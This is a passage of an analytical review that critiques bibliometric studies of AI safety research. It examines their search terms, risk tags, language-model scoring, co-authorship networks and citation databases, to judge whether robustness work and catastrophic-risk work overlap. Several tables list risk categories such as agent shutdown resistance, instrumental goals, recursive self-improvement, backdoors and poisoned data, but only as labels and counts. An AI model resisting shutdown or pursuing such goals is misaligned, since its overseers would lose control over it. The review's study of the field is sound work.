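Juric and colleagues collected their data in January 2020, before most of the research on large language models. They searched for each topic separately and adjusted the search terms in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, until about 90 percent of the results they sampled were relevant. They called this figure "purity", which is the same as precision. It doesn't measure how many relevant papers a search missed.

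| Topic | What a publication had to contain |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Distribution shift | "artificial intelligence" and "distributional shift", with either "generalization" or "safety" |
| Reward hacking | "AI", with "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming" |
| AI ethics | "AI ethics", "machine ethics", "friendly AI" or "good AI"; or else "superintelligence" with "risk", or "existential risk" with "AI" |

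Distribution shift and reward hacking were both low-volume topics. For distribution shift, the low count may reflect the search more than the amount of research. An adversarial-example paper needed only one phrase, which nearly everyone in that area uses, whereas a distribution-shift paper had to meet three conditions. The X-ray paper would fail if it called the problem "covariate shift", or if it referred to "machine learning" throughout and never to "artificial intelligence". Requiring 90 percent purity favours topics with distinctive names. Juric and colleagues dropped some topics, such as verifiability, because they couldn't find a search that was pure enough.

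Juric and colleagues described reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) as more focused on long-term research goals, and said these topics received less attention than others. They thought this might be partly because some organisations had decided not to publish their work. They attributed the growth of adversarial robustness mainly to near-term applications in areas such as transportation and medicine. But they acknowledged that they hadn't read all the papers, and they don't say how they determined what was driving each topic.

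The connection between reward hacking and long-term goals may also come partly from the search terms. "Wireheading" and "reward tampering" were mostly used by people in the AI safety community, so a search for those words would tend to return papers by people with long-term concerns. An engineer who wrote about a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its scoring system might have used none of the four terms. So the result is reasonable evidence about the people who used this vocabulary in 2019, but much weaker evidence about everyone who had run into the problem.

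The last row of the table is the most useful here. Juric and colleagues counted papers on existential risk under AI ethics, separately from the technical topics. A paper that discussed both adversarial examples and existential risk could have matched two searches, and the number of such papers would have been a simple measure of shared vocabulary. Juric and colleagues had the results needed to count this overlap but did not report it.

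### Papers that call themselves "AI safety"

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) uses the narrowest definition. It counts publications in Scopus with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search found 608 from 1995 to June 2025, about a hundredth of ETO's total, which covers a much shorter period. The X-ray paper would be included only if its authors or indexers had used one of the two phrases in those fields.

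A search for a narrow phrase can still return papers on very different subjects. The 20 most-cited works in the corpus include a survey of out-of-distribution detection, a classification of global catastrophic risks from AI, and a review of methods for monitoring aircraft batteries. They don't include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known paper with the search phrase in its title, probably because it is a preprint and the 608 documents in the corpus are almost all conference papers, journal articles and parts of books.

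Azmi and colleagues also mapped the keywords using VOSviewer, software that links keywords that occur on the same paper and groups those that often occur together. One group contained "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment". "Adversarial attacks" and "robustness" appeared with "cybersecurity", and "ethics" appeared with "AI governance" and "responsible AI".

Papers on robustness and papers on existential risk both appear on a map like this because the search selected papers that use one of two phrases, so their presence together doesn't show that they belong to one field. "Robustness" and "existential risk" can each be linked to the keyword "AI safety" without ever occurring on the same paper, in which case they share only that label.

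A better test would be to count the papers with both kinds of keyword and compare that count with the number expected by chance, which the study gives enough information to estimate. "Adversarial machine learning" appears on 40 papers. "Existential risk" isn't among the 20 most frequent keywords, the last of which appears on 25 papers, so it appears on 25 at most. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of papers with both would be at most 40 × 25 / 608, or about 1.6. Finding no such papers would therefore not be very surprising, and finding three or four might be luck. The corpus is too small for this comparison to settle much, at least with single keywords.

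Azmi and colleagues make one claim about citations, that technical works are heavily cited within technical clusters, while governance research forms fairly isolated clusters with less than 10 percent "cross-referencing". I put little weight on this number, partly because the paper never explains what it is a percentage of. The methods section describes maps of keywords and co-authors but no map of citations between papers. The paper also refers to a figure that it doesn't contain, and gives the total number of citations as 6,071 in one place and 3,971 in another (the second fits its stated average of 6.53 per paper). Even if the 10 percent is right, it concerns governance and technical research, and robustness researchers and people who write about extinction could both be on the technical side.

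One author can also strongly affect a corpus of this size. Roman Yampolskiy, who has written about superintelligence for years, accounts for 25 of the 608 publications.

### What the label reveals about concern with catastrophe

A paper in ETO's corpus is probably about making AI systems work as intended. Someone who has never thought about catastrophe can easily write such a paper, and ETO's definition was meant to include that work. The phrase "AI safety" in an abstract is a little more informative, because researchers may use it to place their work in a particular discussion, though they may also use it in a paper about something like aircraft batteries.

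A stricter definition of AI safety captures work more closely related to catastrophic risk but leaves out most robustness research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a project in which a language model classified 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The safety category covered work on frontier AI and misalignment (systems pursuing goals their designers didn't intend), while reliability and explainability went in other categories. Only 4.2 percent of the papers qualified, although the share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Adversarial robustness accounted for 298 papers over the whole period.

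In 2019, only nine of 2,701 papers counted as AI safety. Research on adversarial examples had been growing quickly for about two years, so the classifier almost certainly put most of it in another category. ETO's definition would normally count the same papers as safety research. The two studies could therefore report very different amounts of robustness work in "AI safety" without any disagreement about the papers' content.

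Even the stricter label does not reliably show concern about catastrophic risk. The project team considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but decided against it because language models judged this badly and human judgements could contradict one another. The team also looked for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 that the team could check from 2026. Much of the recent growth has therefore come from people with no visible tie to those organisations or funders. Some may be very worried about catastrophe, while others may just have found an interesting problem in a popular area.

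## Which risks do safety papers address when each one is read and coded?

A person who reads a paper can consider what problem the researchers had in mind, while keyword lists and classifiers rely on its wording. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them by the risks they address. They were responding to the view, increasingly common in public debate, that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They worried that this view could exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general.

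### How the review arrived at 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on November 1, 2023. A paper needed a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "AGI", in its title, abstract or author keywords, and also a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also required a word connected with some stage in the life of an AI system, but "model", "data" and "system" all qualified, so this can't have excluded much. The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, which means following citations outward from a few starting papers, in this case 11, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

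The reviewers screened these papers by title and abstract, read the full texts of those that passed, and kept about one in seven of the original set. They dropped any paper that wasn't mainly about AI, that didn't give a clear need for safe AI as part of its motivation, or that was useful only in one narrow domain. They would probably have dropped the chest X-ray paper for the last reason, unless its team presented the training method as useful outside radiology.

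The rule about motivation is stricter than anything in CSET's brief, where Toner and Acharya accepted any paper on a suitable topic. But concern about any kind of safety satisfied the rule, so a team worried about a robot arm hitting a factory worker qualified as easily as a team worried about extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk, building on an earlier classification from DeepMind.

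| Risk type (most frequent first) | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled data, corrupted inputs, brittle representations |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody understands; privacy violations |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while learning |
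| Adversarial attacks | Adversarial examples, poisoned data, backdoors |
| Non-stationary distributions | Unfamiliar inputs, changing environments |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that modify themselves or resist correction; existential risk |

Neither robustness research nor reward misspecification is one of these types. Robustness research is spread over several of them, mainly noise and outliers, adversarial attacks and non-stationary distributions. Wireheading appears under both control enforcement and undesirable behaviour, and badly specified rewards appear under unsafe exploration.

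The papers that directly discuss existential risk fall under undesirable behaviour, the least common type, which also includes mathematical work on self-modifying agents. The papers on existential risk offer theoretical arguments about how a malevolent or superintelligent AI might arise and how people might contain it. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for a general audience, that "only a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk. About two-thirds of the 383 proposed or tested a concrete technique for making systems safer.

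According to the review, earlier papers that train agents in simulation were mostly about technical problems in reinforcement learning, while recent ones explicitly discuss matching an agent's rewards to human goals. This fits Toner and Acharya's impression that much reward-learning research began with other aims. It doesn't show that the newer papers are about catastrophe, since a researcher can want a household robot to respect its owner's preferences without worrying about larger risks.

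### The pluralist conclusion and the search behind it

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that the field needs a pluralistic idea of AI safety that includes all the motives researchers have. They see most of the work as a continuation of safety engineering in areas such as aviation and nuclear power. They also think the usual division between near-term and long-term problems is too simple, because topics such as adversarial robustness matter on both timescales. They say they don't want to diminish concern about existential risk.

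Kasirzadeh answers two objections to this position. The first is that fixes for today's systems won't scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. This answer is reasonable if AI failures are small enough to learn from, which people who fear extinction doubt. The second objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. She accepts that this focus has value, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

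The conclusion rests partly on how common each type of risk was, which the search affected. One of its three safety words was "robust", so it was bound to find many papers on robustness, and it's not very surprising that noise and outliers were the most common type. In machine learning and statistics, "robust" often just means that a method still works when the data are messy. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that one of the four groups of terms in their corpus centred on supervised learning, with methods such as random forests and support vector machines. This is ordinary machine learning, much of it older than the current debate about AI safety. Removing every paper that matched only through "robust" would show whether those papers affected the order of the eight types.

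The search terms included "robust", which helped find robustness research, but none referred to catastrophe. A paper on existential risk from AI could be included only if its title, abstract or keywords also contained a word like "safety" or "alignment", or if the snowball sampling picked it up. Many such papers do use those words.

Leaving out most preprints probably pushed the result in the same direction. Much of the writing on long-term risk consists of preprints (such as *ARCHES*), reports and forum posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later reviews include more preprints and forum discussions. They also admit some bias in how they labelled papers, but believe it hardly matters with a sample of 383. That would be true of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but a larger sample wouldn't correct for a coder who consistently reads "robustness to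 noise" as a safety concern.

The query looks much too broad to have returned only 2,666 papers. Toney and Probasco found AI papers using "robustness" in 8,758 research clusters, and each paper belongs to one cluster, so there were at least 8,758 such papers by 2021. The two studies used different databases, but the gap is still hard to explain because the query also accepted "safe" and "align" and covered two more years. The methods section doesn't mention another filter, and anyone who reran the published query might get a different set of papers.

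Even with these limitations, the review supports the weaker conclusion that at least a few hundred papers present themselves as work on safe AI and most of them don't discuss extinction. It is much weaker evidence about what share of all safety research these papers represent. There appears to be no published reply that reruns the search or disputes the coding.

### What the tags in a larger corpus count

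Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh dealt with some of these problems in *Bridging the Gap*, which compares AI safety with AI ethics. For safety, they kept the 383 papers and added about 1,400 more, including many preprints, for a total of 1,780. The additions came mainly from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations. For ethics, they used 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences.

The choice of organisations slants the new safety corpus. The list includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which work on catastrophic risk, and Google Research, Meta and the large Quebec AI institute Mila, which work on almost every area of AI. The share of papers on any topic will partly reflect this mixture.

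Working from titles and abstracts, one annotator gave each paper up to three risk tags. These are the most relevant ones here.

| Risk tag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution inputs | 140 |
| Perturbation-based attacks (the usual kind of adversarial example) | 130 |
| Data distribution shifts | 119 |
| Goal and reward misidentification and misspecification | 145 |
| Reward hacking and specification gaming | 97 |
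| Risks from instrumental goals | 120 |
| Recursive self-improvement | 37 |
| Agent shutdown resistance | 34 |

The last three tags are the closest to catastrophic risk. Instrumental goals are subgoals that would help with almost any final goal, such as acquiring resources. Recursive self-improvement means an AI system making itself more capable, then using that capability to improve itself again. There is no tag for existential risk, so a paper on human extinction had to go under another tag. The most frequent safety tag, with 282 papers, is "suboptimal modeling choices", which could describe a problem in nearly any area of machine learning.

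Concerns associated with advanced AI are fairly prominent compared with the earlier review. About as many papers address instrumental goals as distribution shift, as one would expect after adding organisations that study long-term risk. But these are counts of separate groups of papers, so we can't infer from them whether anyone wrote about both topics.

The totals can't answer that question. With 119 papers on distribution shift and 120 on instrumental goals, the number on both could be anything from 0 to 119. The same problem affects the study's comparison of vocabulary, in which words for catastrophic risk and for out-of-distribution errors both turned out to be distinctive of the safety corpus. ("Catastrophic" is also an awkward word to count, because "catastrophic forgetting" is a standard term for a neural network losing old skills as it learns new ones.)

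Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released the annotated dataset, so anyone can count the papers tagged with both distribution shift and instrumental goals. As with the keywords in Azmi and colleagues' corpus, that count would need to be compared with chance. If each of the 1,780 safety papers had exactly two risk tags, each of the 119 papers on distribution shift would have one other tag, and about 3.5 percent of the remaining tags in the corpus would be for instrumental goals. Chance would then produce about four papers with both tags, so a count of two or six would be weak evidence about whether the topics are linked.

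The three-tag limit could also hide real connections. A paper on distribution shift might already have three technical tags, so its paragraph on loss of control would go untagged.

### An astronomy paper among the papers on values

Some tags may also be wrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite *Tackling the Problem of Distributional Shifts* (Barco, Adam and colleagues, 2024) when describing how safety researchers learn human values from demonstrations, but that paper studies images of distant galaxies.

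When a massive object lies between a distant galaxy and a telescope, its gravity bends the galaxy's light and distorts the image. Astronomers can use a neural network to reconstruct the galaxy's true appearance, but the network needs a prior, which describes how galaxies generally look. It usually learns this from simulations or nearby galaxies, which may differ from distant ones. Barco and colleagues show that a network trained on elliptical galaxies gives a biased reconstruction of a spiral galaxy. To reduce this bias, they use the flawed network to make many plausible reconstructions from real observations, train a new network on those, and repeat. After several rounds, the prior is closer to the true population of galaxies and the reconstructions are less biased.

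This paper is about distribution shift, not human values or rewards. It probably entered the corpus because all five authors are affiliated with Mila. The inclusion rules exclude work that belongs to a single domain, so they should have removed it. The word "misspecified" in its subtitle may explain why it was grouped with research on misspecified objectives.

One mistake isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they drew their example citations at random from the annotated papers, which makes it less likely that this is the only mistake. They also acknowledge that they didn't check the risk tags against independent judgements. If the dataset lists the galaxy paper under both distribution shift and value learning, it would count as a paper that joins robustness to human values, though it doesn't discuss human values. Only about four such papers are expected by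 chance, so two or three errors like this could change the result.

Even a correct tag may be weak evidence of a researcher's motive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues as one example of outlier detection. Hendrycks later deliberately left a full discussion of existential risk out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, but his outlier paper has the same kind of tag as papers by people with no interest in existential risk.

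### Scoring how papers discuss another field

In the second part of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The *engagement* scale, described earlier, runs from 1 (no discussion of the other field) to 4 (the central topic). The *integration* scale measures how far a paper brings concerns from both fields into one framework. They used four points so that doubtful cases could not be given a middle score.

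Sharing a topic with the other field doesn't by itself raise a paper's engagement score. If the X-ray team checked that its method worked equally well for men and women, the paper would still score 1, because testing for fairness isn't the same as discussing what ethics researchers believe. To score 3, a paper has to make the other field's positions, or the tensions between the fields, a major theme, so one careful paragraph might well not be enough.

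Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four groups.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

The judge, GPT-6 Luna, had to return the two scores, a short explanation and up to three quotations as evidence. It had no full text for 19 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group and a random 100 from inside it.

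They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned scores at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In ETO's labelling exercise, where people agreed on 75 percent of articles and would have agreed on about 57 percent by chance, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.42.

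The final kappa between the researchers and the model was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, which researchers commonly describe as "substantial" agreement. But the initial values were only 0.48 and 0.38. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. This may well have corrected some careless readings, but it means the final values don't measure agreement between independent judges. The initial values are a better guide to how the model would do on papers that nobody checks.

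By the final scores, 95.4 percent of papers were disengaged. In practice, the term covers any paper with two low scores, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly define it as a deliberate refusal to engage. About a third of safety papers mentioned ethics in some way and still counted as disengaged. The 95.4 percent figure does not measure whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together.

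The check of 100 papers is rather small for the size of the disengaged group. Even if the model had made no mistakes on those 100, up to about 3 percent of the group, or roughly 100 papers, could still belong elsewhere. If they did, the share of disengaged papers would remain above 90 percent, but the other three groups, which now total 163 papers, would grow by more than half.

### Robustness was absent from the bridging papers

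None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers had a tag for robustness and adversarial resilience as a way of reducing risk, compared with 20.19 percent of disengaged papers. At that rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would have had the tag.

About 25 percent of bridging papers and 38 percent of confrontational papers addressed reward learning, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explain that bridging papers often apply a safety method such as reward modelling to an ethical question, like whose values a system should follow, while confrontational papers cast doubt on whether a single target could represent values that people disagree about. A similar argument seems less likely to arise in a paper on noisy images.

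The absence of robustness may be partly due to the method. Papers that discuss the relationship between two fields at length are usually about ideas or policy, not new defences against adversarial examples, and annotators reading their abstracts will probably tag them that way. The result shows that technical robustness papers rarely discuss AI ethics as a field, but not that robustness researchers are unaware of the ethical questions.

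The engagement scale measures discussion between safety and ethics, so it bears on catastrophic risk only indirectly. A robustness paper with ten pages on human extinction and nothing on ethics would score 1 and count as disengaged, while an ethics paper that dismisses fears of extinction as a distraction could score 4. The 95.4 percent figure is therefore not the share of papers that ignore catastrophe. Measuring that share would require adapting the scale to cover long-term risk.

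Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identify the main risks and remedies in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. It coded catastrophic or existential AI risk as central in 15 percent of the bridging papers (nine) and 16 percent of the confrontational ones (five). No paper in either group had the robustness tag, but about three of these 14 would have had it if the tag were as common among them as among the disengaged papers. However, 14 is a small number, nobody independently checked the model's coding, and these papers are in the sample because they discuss the other field. A paper about extinction that didn't discuss ethics would be in the disengaged group, along with nearly all the robustness research.

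## Do researchers on robustness and on catastrophic risk share authors and sources?

Shared authors or sources could connect robustness research to work on catastrophic risk even if the robustness papers never mention extinction. However, the largest co-authorship study in this area compares AI safety with AI ethics rather than comparing two kinds of safety research.

### Who works with whom in safety and ethics

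For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conference venues from 2020 to 2025. They kept the 11,831 that contained at least one keyword from their lists for safety and ethics. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

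Each paper's field also depended on its keywords. The 2,874 papers with only safety keywords were "pure safety", the 2,959 with only ethics keywords were "pure ethics", and the other 609 were mixed. Authors were labeled according to their papers, and just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed.

The main result is a homophily of 83.1 percent, which means that 83.1 percent of the ties in the network join members of the same group. In a simple example, Ana, Ben and Cai work on safety, and each pair has written a paper together. Dev, Emma and Femi work on ethics and have done the same. Cai has also written a paper with Dev. Six of the seven ties are within a group, so homophily is 6/7, or 86 percent.

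An analyst needs a null model to judge whether 86 percent is surprising. One such model, the label shuffle, keeps the seven ties and assigns the three safety labels and three ethics labels at random. The 20 possible labellings have an average homophily of 40 percent. Only the original labelling and the same one with safety and ethics swapped reach 86 percent. Chance would therefore produce a result this high 10 percent of the time, so an analyst can't rule out luck with a network this small.

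The other kind, rewiring, keeps everyone's label and number of collaborators but changes who works with whom. For example, the ties Ana–Ben and Emma–Femi might become Ana–Emma and Ben–Femi, which lowers homophily to 4/7, or 57 percent. Repeating these swaps many times shows how much separation to expect just because some people have more collaborators than others.

Roytburg and Miller ran each model 1,000 times, and chance very rarely produced a homophily as high as theirs. Their other figures allow a rough estimate of the chance level. Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and of those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2 percent were with another ethics researcher. These figures are consistent with the overall homophily of 83.1 percent if about 47 percent of ties were within safety, 36 percent within ethics and 17 percent between the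 two. Random pairing in the same proportions would give a homophily of about 50 percent.

That comparison probably overstates the separation, because authors get their labels from the papers they write together. Under the literal definitions, a pure safety author can never have written a paper with a pure ethics author, since their paper would need to have only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100 percent. Since some ties do cross between the groups, the calculation must have put at least some mixed authors on one side or the other, but the paper doesn't explain how.

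A weaker version of the problem remains even then. Suppose two people have written three papers each, one of them together, and a coin toss labels each paper "safety" or "ethics". If each person takes the label of most of their papers, the two people will match 62.5 percent of the time, not 50 percent. If they wrote two of their three papers together, they will match 75 percent of the time. A better null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

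The study's second network avoids this circularity because it links papers that share an author and labels each paper by its own wording. Homophily in this network was 71.2 percent, compared with roughly 52 percent expected by chance, using the same kind of calculation. This is decent evidence that researchers tend to specialise in safety or ethics, though the gap is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

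### How unusual the bridges are

According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics. The table behind this claim ranks authors rather than papers, and in it 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers pass through the 5 percent of authors with the most collaborators. In the invented network, every path between the two groups passes through Cai and Dev.

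| Share of shortest safety–ethics paths through | Observed | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With the labels shuffled, the top 5 percent still carry 86.4 percent of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in the network have very many collaborators, and it would appear between almost any two groups of authors. The difference of 1.7 points is statistically significant but small.

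Roytburg and Miller describe the connections as extremely fragile, because the paths through the top 1 percent vanish once 100 authors are removed. But the top 1 percent of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so the 100 removed probably included the people whose paths the measure counts. The figure also drops to zero in both null models.

Their measure of distance gives a more modest result. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random. Among pairs of ethics researchers, only 15.0 percent are. A typical ethics researcher in this network is therefore slightly more likely to have a short path to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, partly because the safety side is better connected.

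### Robustness and extinction share a label

These results can't show whether robustness researchers are separate from people who work on catastrophic risk, because the study counts both as safety researchers. Even if nobody in the corpus who studies distribution shift had ever worked with anyone who writes about extinction, the ties within each group would still count as ties within safety, and the safety figure could be just as high.

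The appendix confirms that the categories overlap. It says there are 114 safety keywords but prints 81, including these:

| Subject | Safety keywords |
|---|---|
| Robustness and distribution shift | "AI robustness", "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution", "adversarial testing" |
| Reward misspecification | "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "objective misspecification", "Goodhart's law" |
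| Catastrophic risk | "existential risk", "global catastrophic risk", "AI-driven catastrophe", "loss of control" |

(Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The language model's instructions also defined AI safety to include both robustness and avoiding catastrophic risks.

The printed list omits "adversarial example", "adversarial robustness" and plain "robustness", and few technical papers would call their subject "AI robustness". The list has "distributional shift", but machine-learning researchers often write "distribution shift". Unless the missing 33 keywords cover these terms, the corpus could lack much of the research in CSET's robustness clusters. The X-ray paper would probably be missing too, because the model was instructed to exclude papers that merely apply AI to another domain.

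However, the list includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in a paper on almost anything. A fairness paper that mentions validation would match a safety keyword and be classed as mixed. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41 percent. The language model was meant to remove such errors, and human annotators agreed with more than 90 percent of its decisions in a sample. But it determined only whether a paper stayed in the corpus, and the keywords still determined which side the paper was on.

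The filter's effect also varied widely between conferences. It kept 602 of the 613 matching papers from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, but only 1,038 of 1,970 from NeurIPS, which publishes similar work. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it may affect which authors appear in the network.

The published version of *Mind the Gap!*, from July 2026, links to the code and filtered data. The keywords are grouped under headings, including one for catastrophic and existential outcomes, so someone could use them to split the safety papers and recalculate homophily. The new labels would have to allow for papers on both subjects, and there may be too few papers on extinction at these conferences for a reliable result.

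### Why not use citations?

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations partly because citations are noisy and partly because AI researchers collaborate so much that the co-authorship network is dense. They also thought that the direction of citations made it harder to study separation between groups.

Citations are a noisy measure, since people cite papers for many reasons, but co-authorship depends heavily on where people work and whom they know. Two researchers at different companies may follow each other's work closely and never be free to publish together. Citations can also link a researcher to a 1986 paper whose authors have retired. The limitations section acknowledges much of this, describing the results as a measure of social and institutional separation that doesn't rule out an exchange of ideas.

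Citations are useful here because they have a direction. People who write about catastrophe might often cite robustness papers, while robustness researchers never cite work on catastrophe. Co-authorship data can't distinguish this from a case where neither group reads the other.

### Databases that start from motive

Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), started instead with researchers who were already worried about advanced AI. "TAI" is transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. To be included, a paper had to help ensure good outcomes from such AI and be directly motivated by that goal. It didn't need to mention transformative AI, but Riedel and Deibel excluded it if they thought someone would probably have written it without that motivation.

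They illustrated the rule with research on adversarial examples. They thought this work was motivated by capabilities and near-term safety, and that a database accepting everything relevant to safety would have had to include all of it. But they didn't want to penalise authors who avoided mentioning transformative AI for the sake of appearances. They admitted that judging motives is subjective. It also requires information from outside the paper. Most of the organisations they contacted helped them fill gaps in their lists of publications.

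The first version of the database was meant to be complete only for formal research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that worked on the safety of transformative AI, including DeepMind, OpenAI and CSET itself. It contained about 360 of these items, plus about 570 from earlier years, other organisations and less formal sources such as blog posts.

Riedel and Deibel listed robustness as one kind of technical safety research but didn't count the papers on it separately, because they sorted the database only into technical work and "meta" work, such as forecasting and governance. They noticed that papers on the borderline of their subject, closer to topics like autonomous vehicles and interpretability, had wider audiences and could dominate the citation counts. This is consistent with mainstream researchers citing those papers for ordinary technical reasons, but the counts were Google Scholar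 totals, with no breakdown of who cited what.

The papers that Riedel and Deibel rejected may be the most useful for this question. Many of their candidates came from earlier reviews and bibliographies of AI safety, and they kept the unsuitable ones in the library under the tag "NotSafety", with another tag for borderline cases. They mention classifying more than 1,500 papers, which suggests that at least 500 or so received one of these tags. Some of these are presumably mainstream papers that people concerned about advanced AI had thought worth listing, so counting the robustness papers among them would provide some evidence of shared sources.

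*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, built on this database. It analysed 707 arXiv papers on AI alignment and 1,679 papers that they cited. The alignment literature formed five clusters, none devoted to robustness. The lack of a robustness cluster may mean that the collection contained little robustness work, or that this work was spread over several clusters. The study didn't report what share of the papers were about robustness.

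Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell the alignment papers from the papers they cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that if you pick one paper from each group at random, the classifier will rate the alignment paper as more alignment-like 75 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The two groups were different but overlapped a good deal. The overlap may exist because alignment researchers were drawing on technical work much like their own, or because some of the cited papers were alignment research that the original collection had missed. Because the test covered only the sources of alignment papers, it can't show whether the cited researchers were reading alignment papers in return.

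Both collections are now dated. Riedel and Deibel's post appeared in December 2020 and the alignment study in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Many more people have since begun publishing safety research at the main machine-learning conferences.

The alignment study also found that a substantial part of the research appeared on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for the field. A corpus of conference papers would miss all of that work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. If so, a conference network is most likely to leave out the people whose links to robustness research matter most here.

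### What selection by motive misses

*Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, argues for reading the kind of paper that Riedel and Deibel excluded. It suggests systematically searching technical research for results that matter to safety but were not produced for that purpose. Its examples include a 1998 paper on learning to ride a bicycle from rewards (relevant to reward misspecification), a 1986 paper on learning from noisy data (distribution shift), and "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (adversarial examples). The post says that demonstrations like these had already suggested directions for safety research, though informally.

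The post supports its argument with a few well-chosen examples, but it doesn't show how often such borrowing happens. If the post is right, the mainstream literature matters to work on catastrophic risk mainly as a source of ideas. That connection would appear in the reference lists of papers about advanced AI, and perhaps not in the robustness papers at all.

### A network of 200 well-known papers

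*What holds AI safety together?*, a recent forum post by social science PhD students, maps who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students wanted a sample of what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers, found others through social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers, and compared the result with four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

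The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10 percent had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60 percent of the top quarter of authors when ranked by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others. The students concluded that people who moved between universities and companies kept the field connected.

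The students also calculated assortativity, which is similar to homophily but corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean that institutions worked only with others of the same type, such as universities with universities, and 0 would mean that they mixed at random. The score was 0.087, so institutional type was a weak barrier in this sample. The students didn't label papers by subject, so there is no equivalent score for robustness and catastrophic risk.

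The sampling probably made the network look more connected than the field is, because a search for papers by prominent researchers finds papers that share authors. Large teams also have a strong influence on the network. The students reduced the weight of each tie on a paper with *n* authors to 1/√(*n* − 1), but a ten-author paper has 45 pairs, each with a weight of 1/3, so it contributes 15 times as much total weight as a two-author paper.

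Several commenters objected that the sample was too small. One pointed out that MATS, a research training programme, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that this could be a problem and that a larger, less selective corpus would be a good check. They had avoided keywords for fear of distorting the picture of such a fragmented field.

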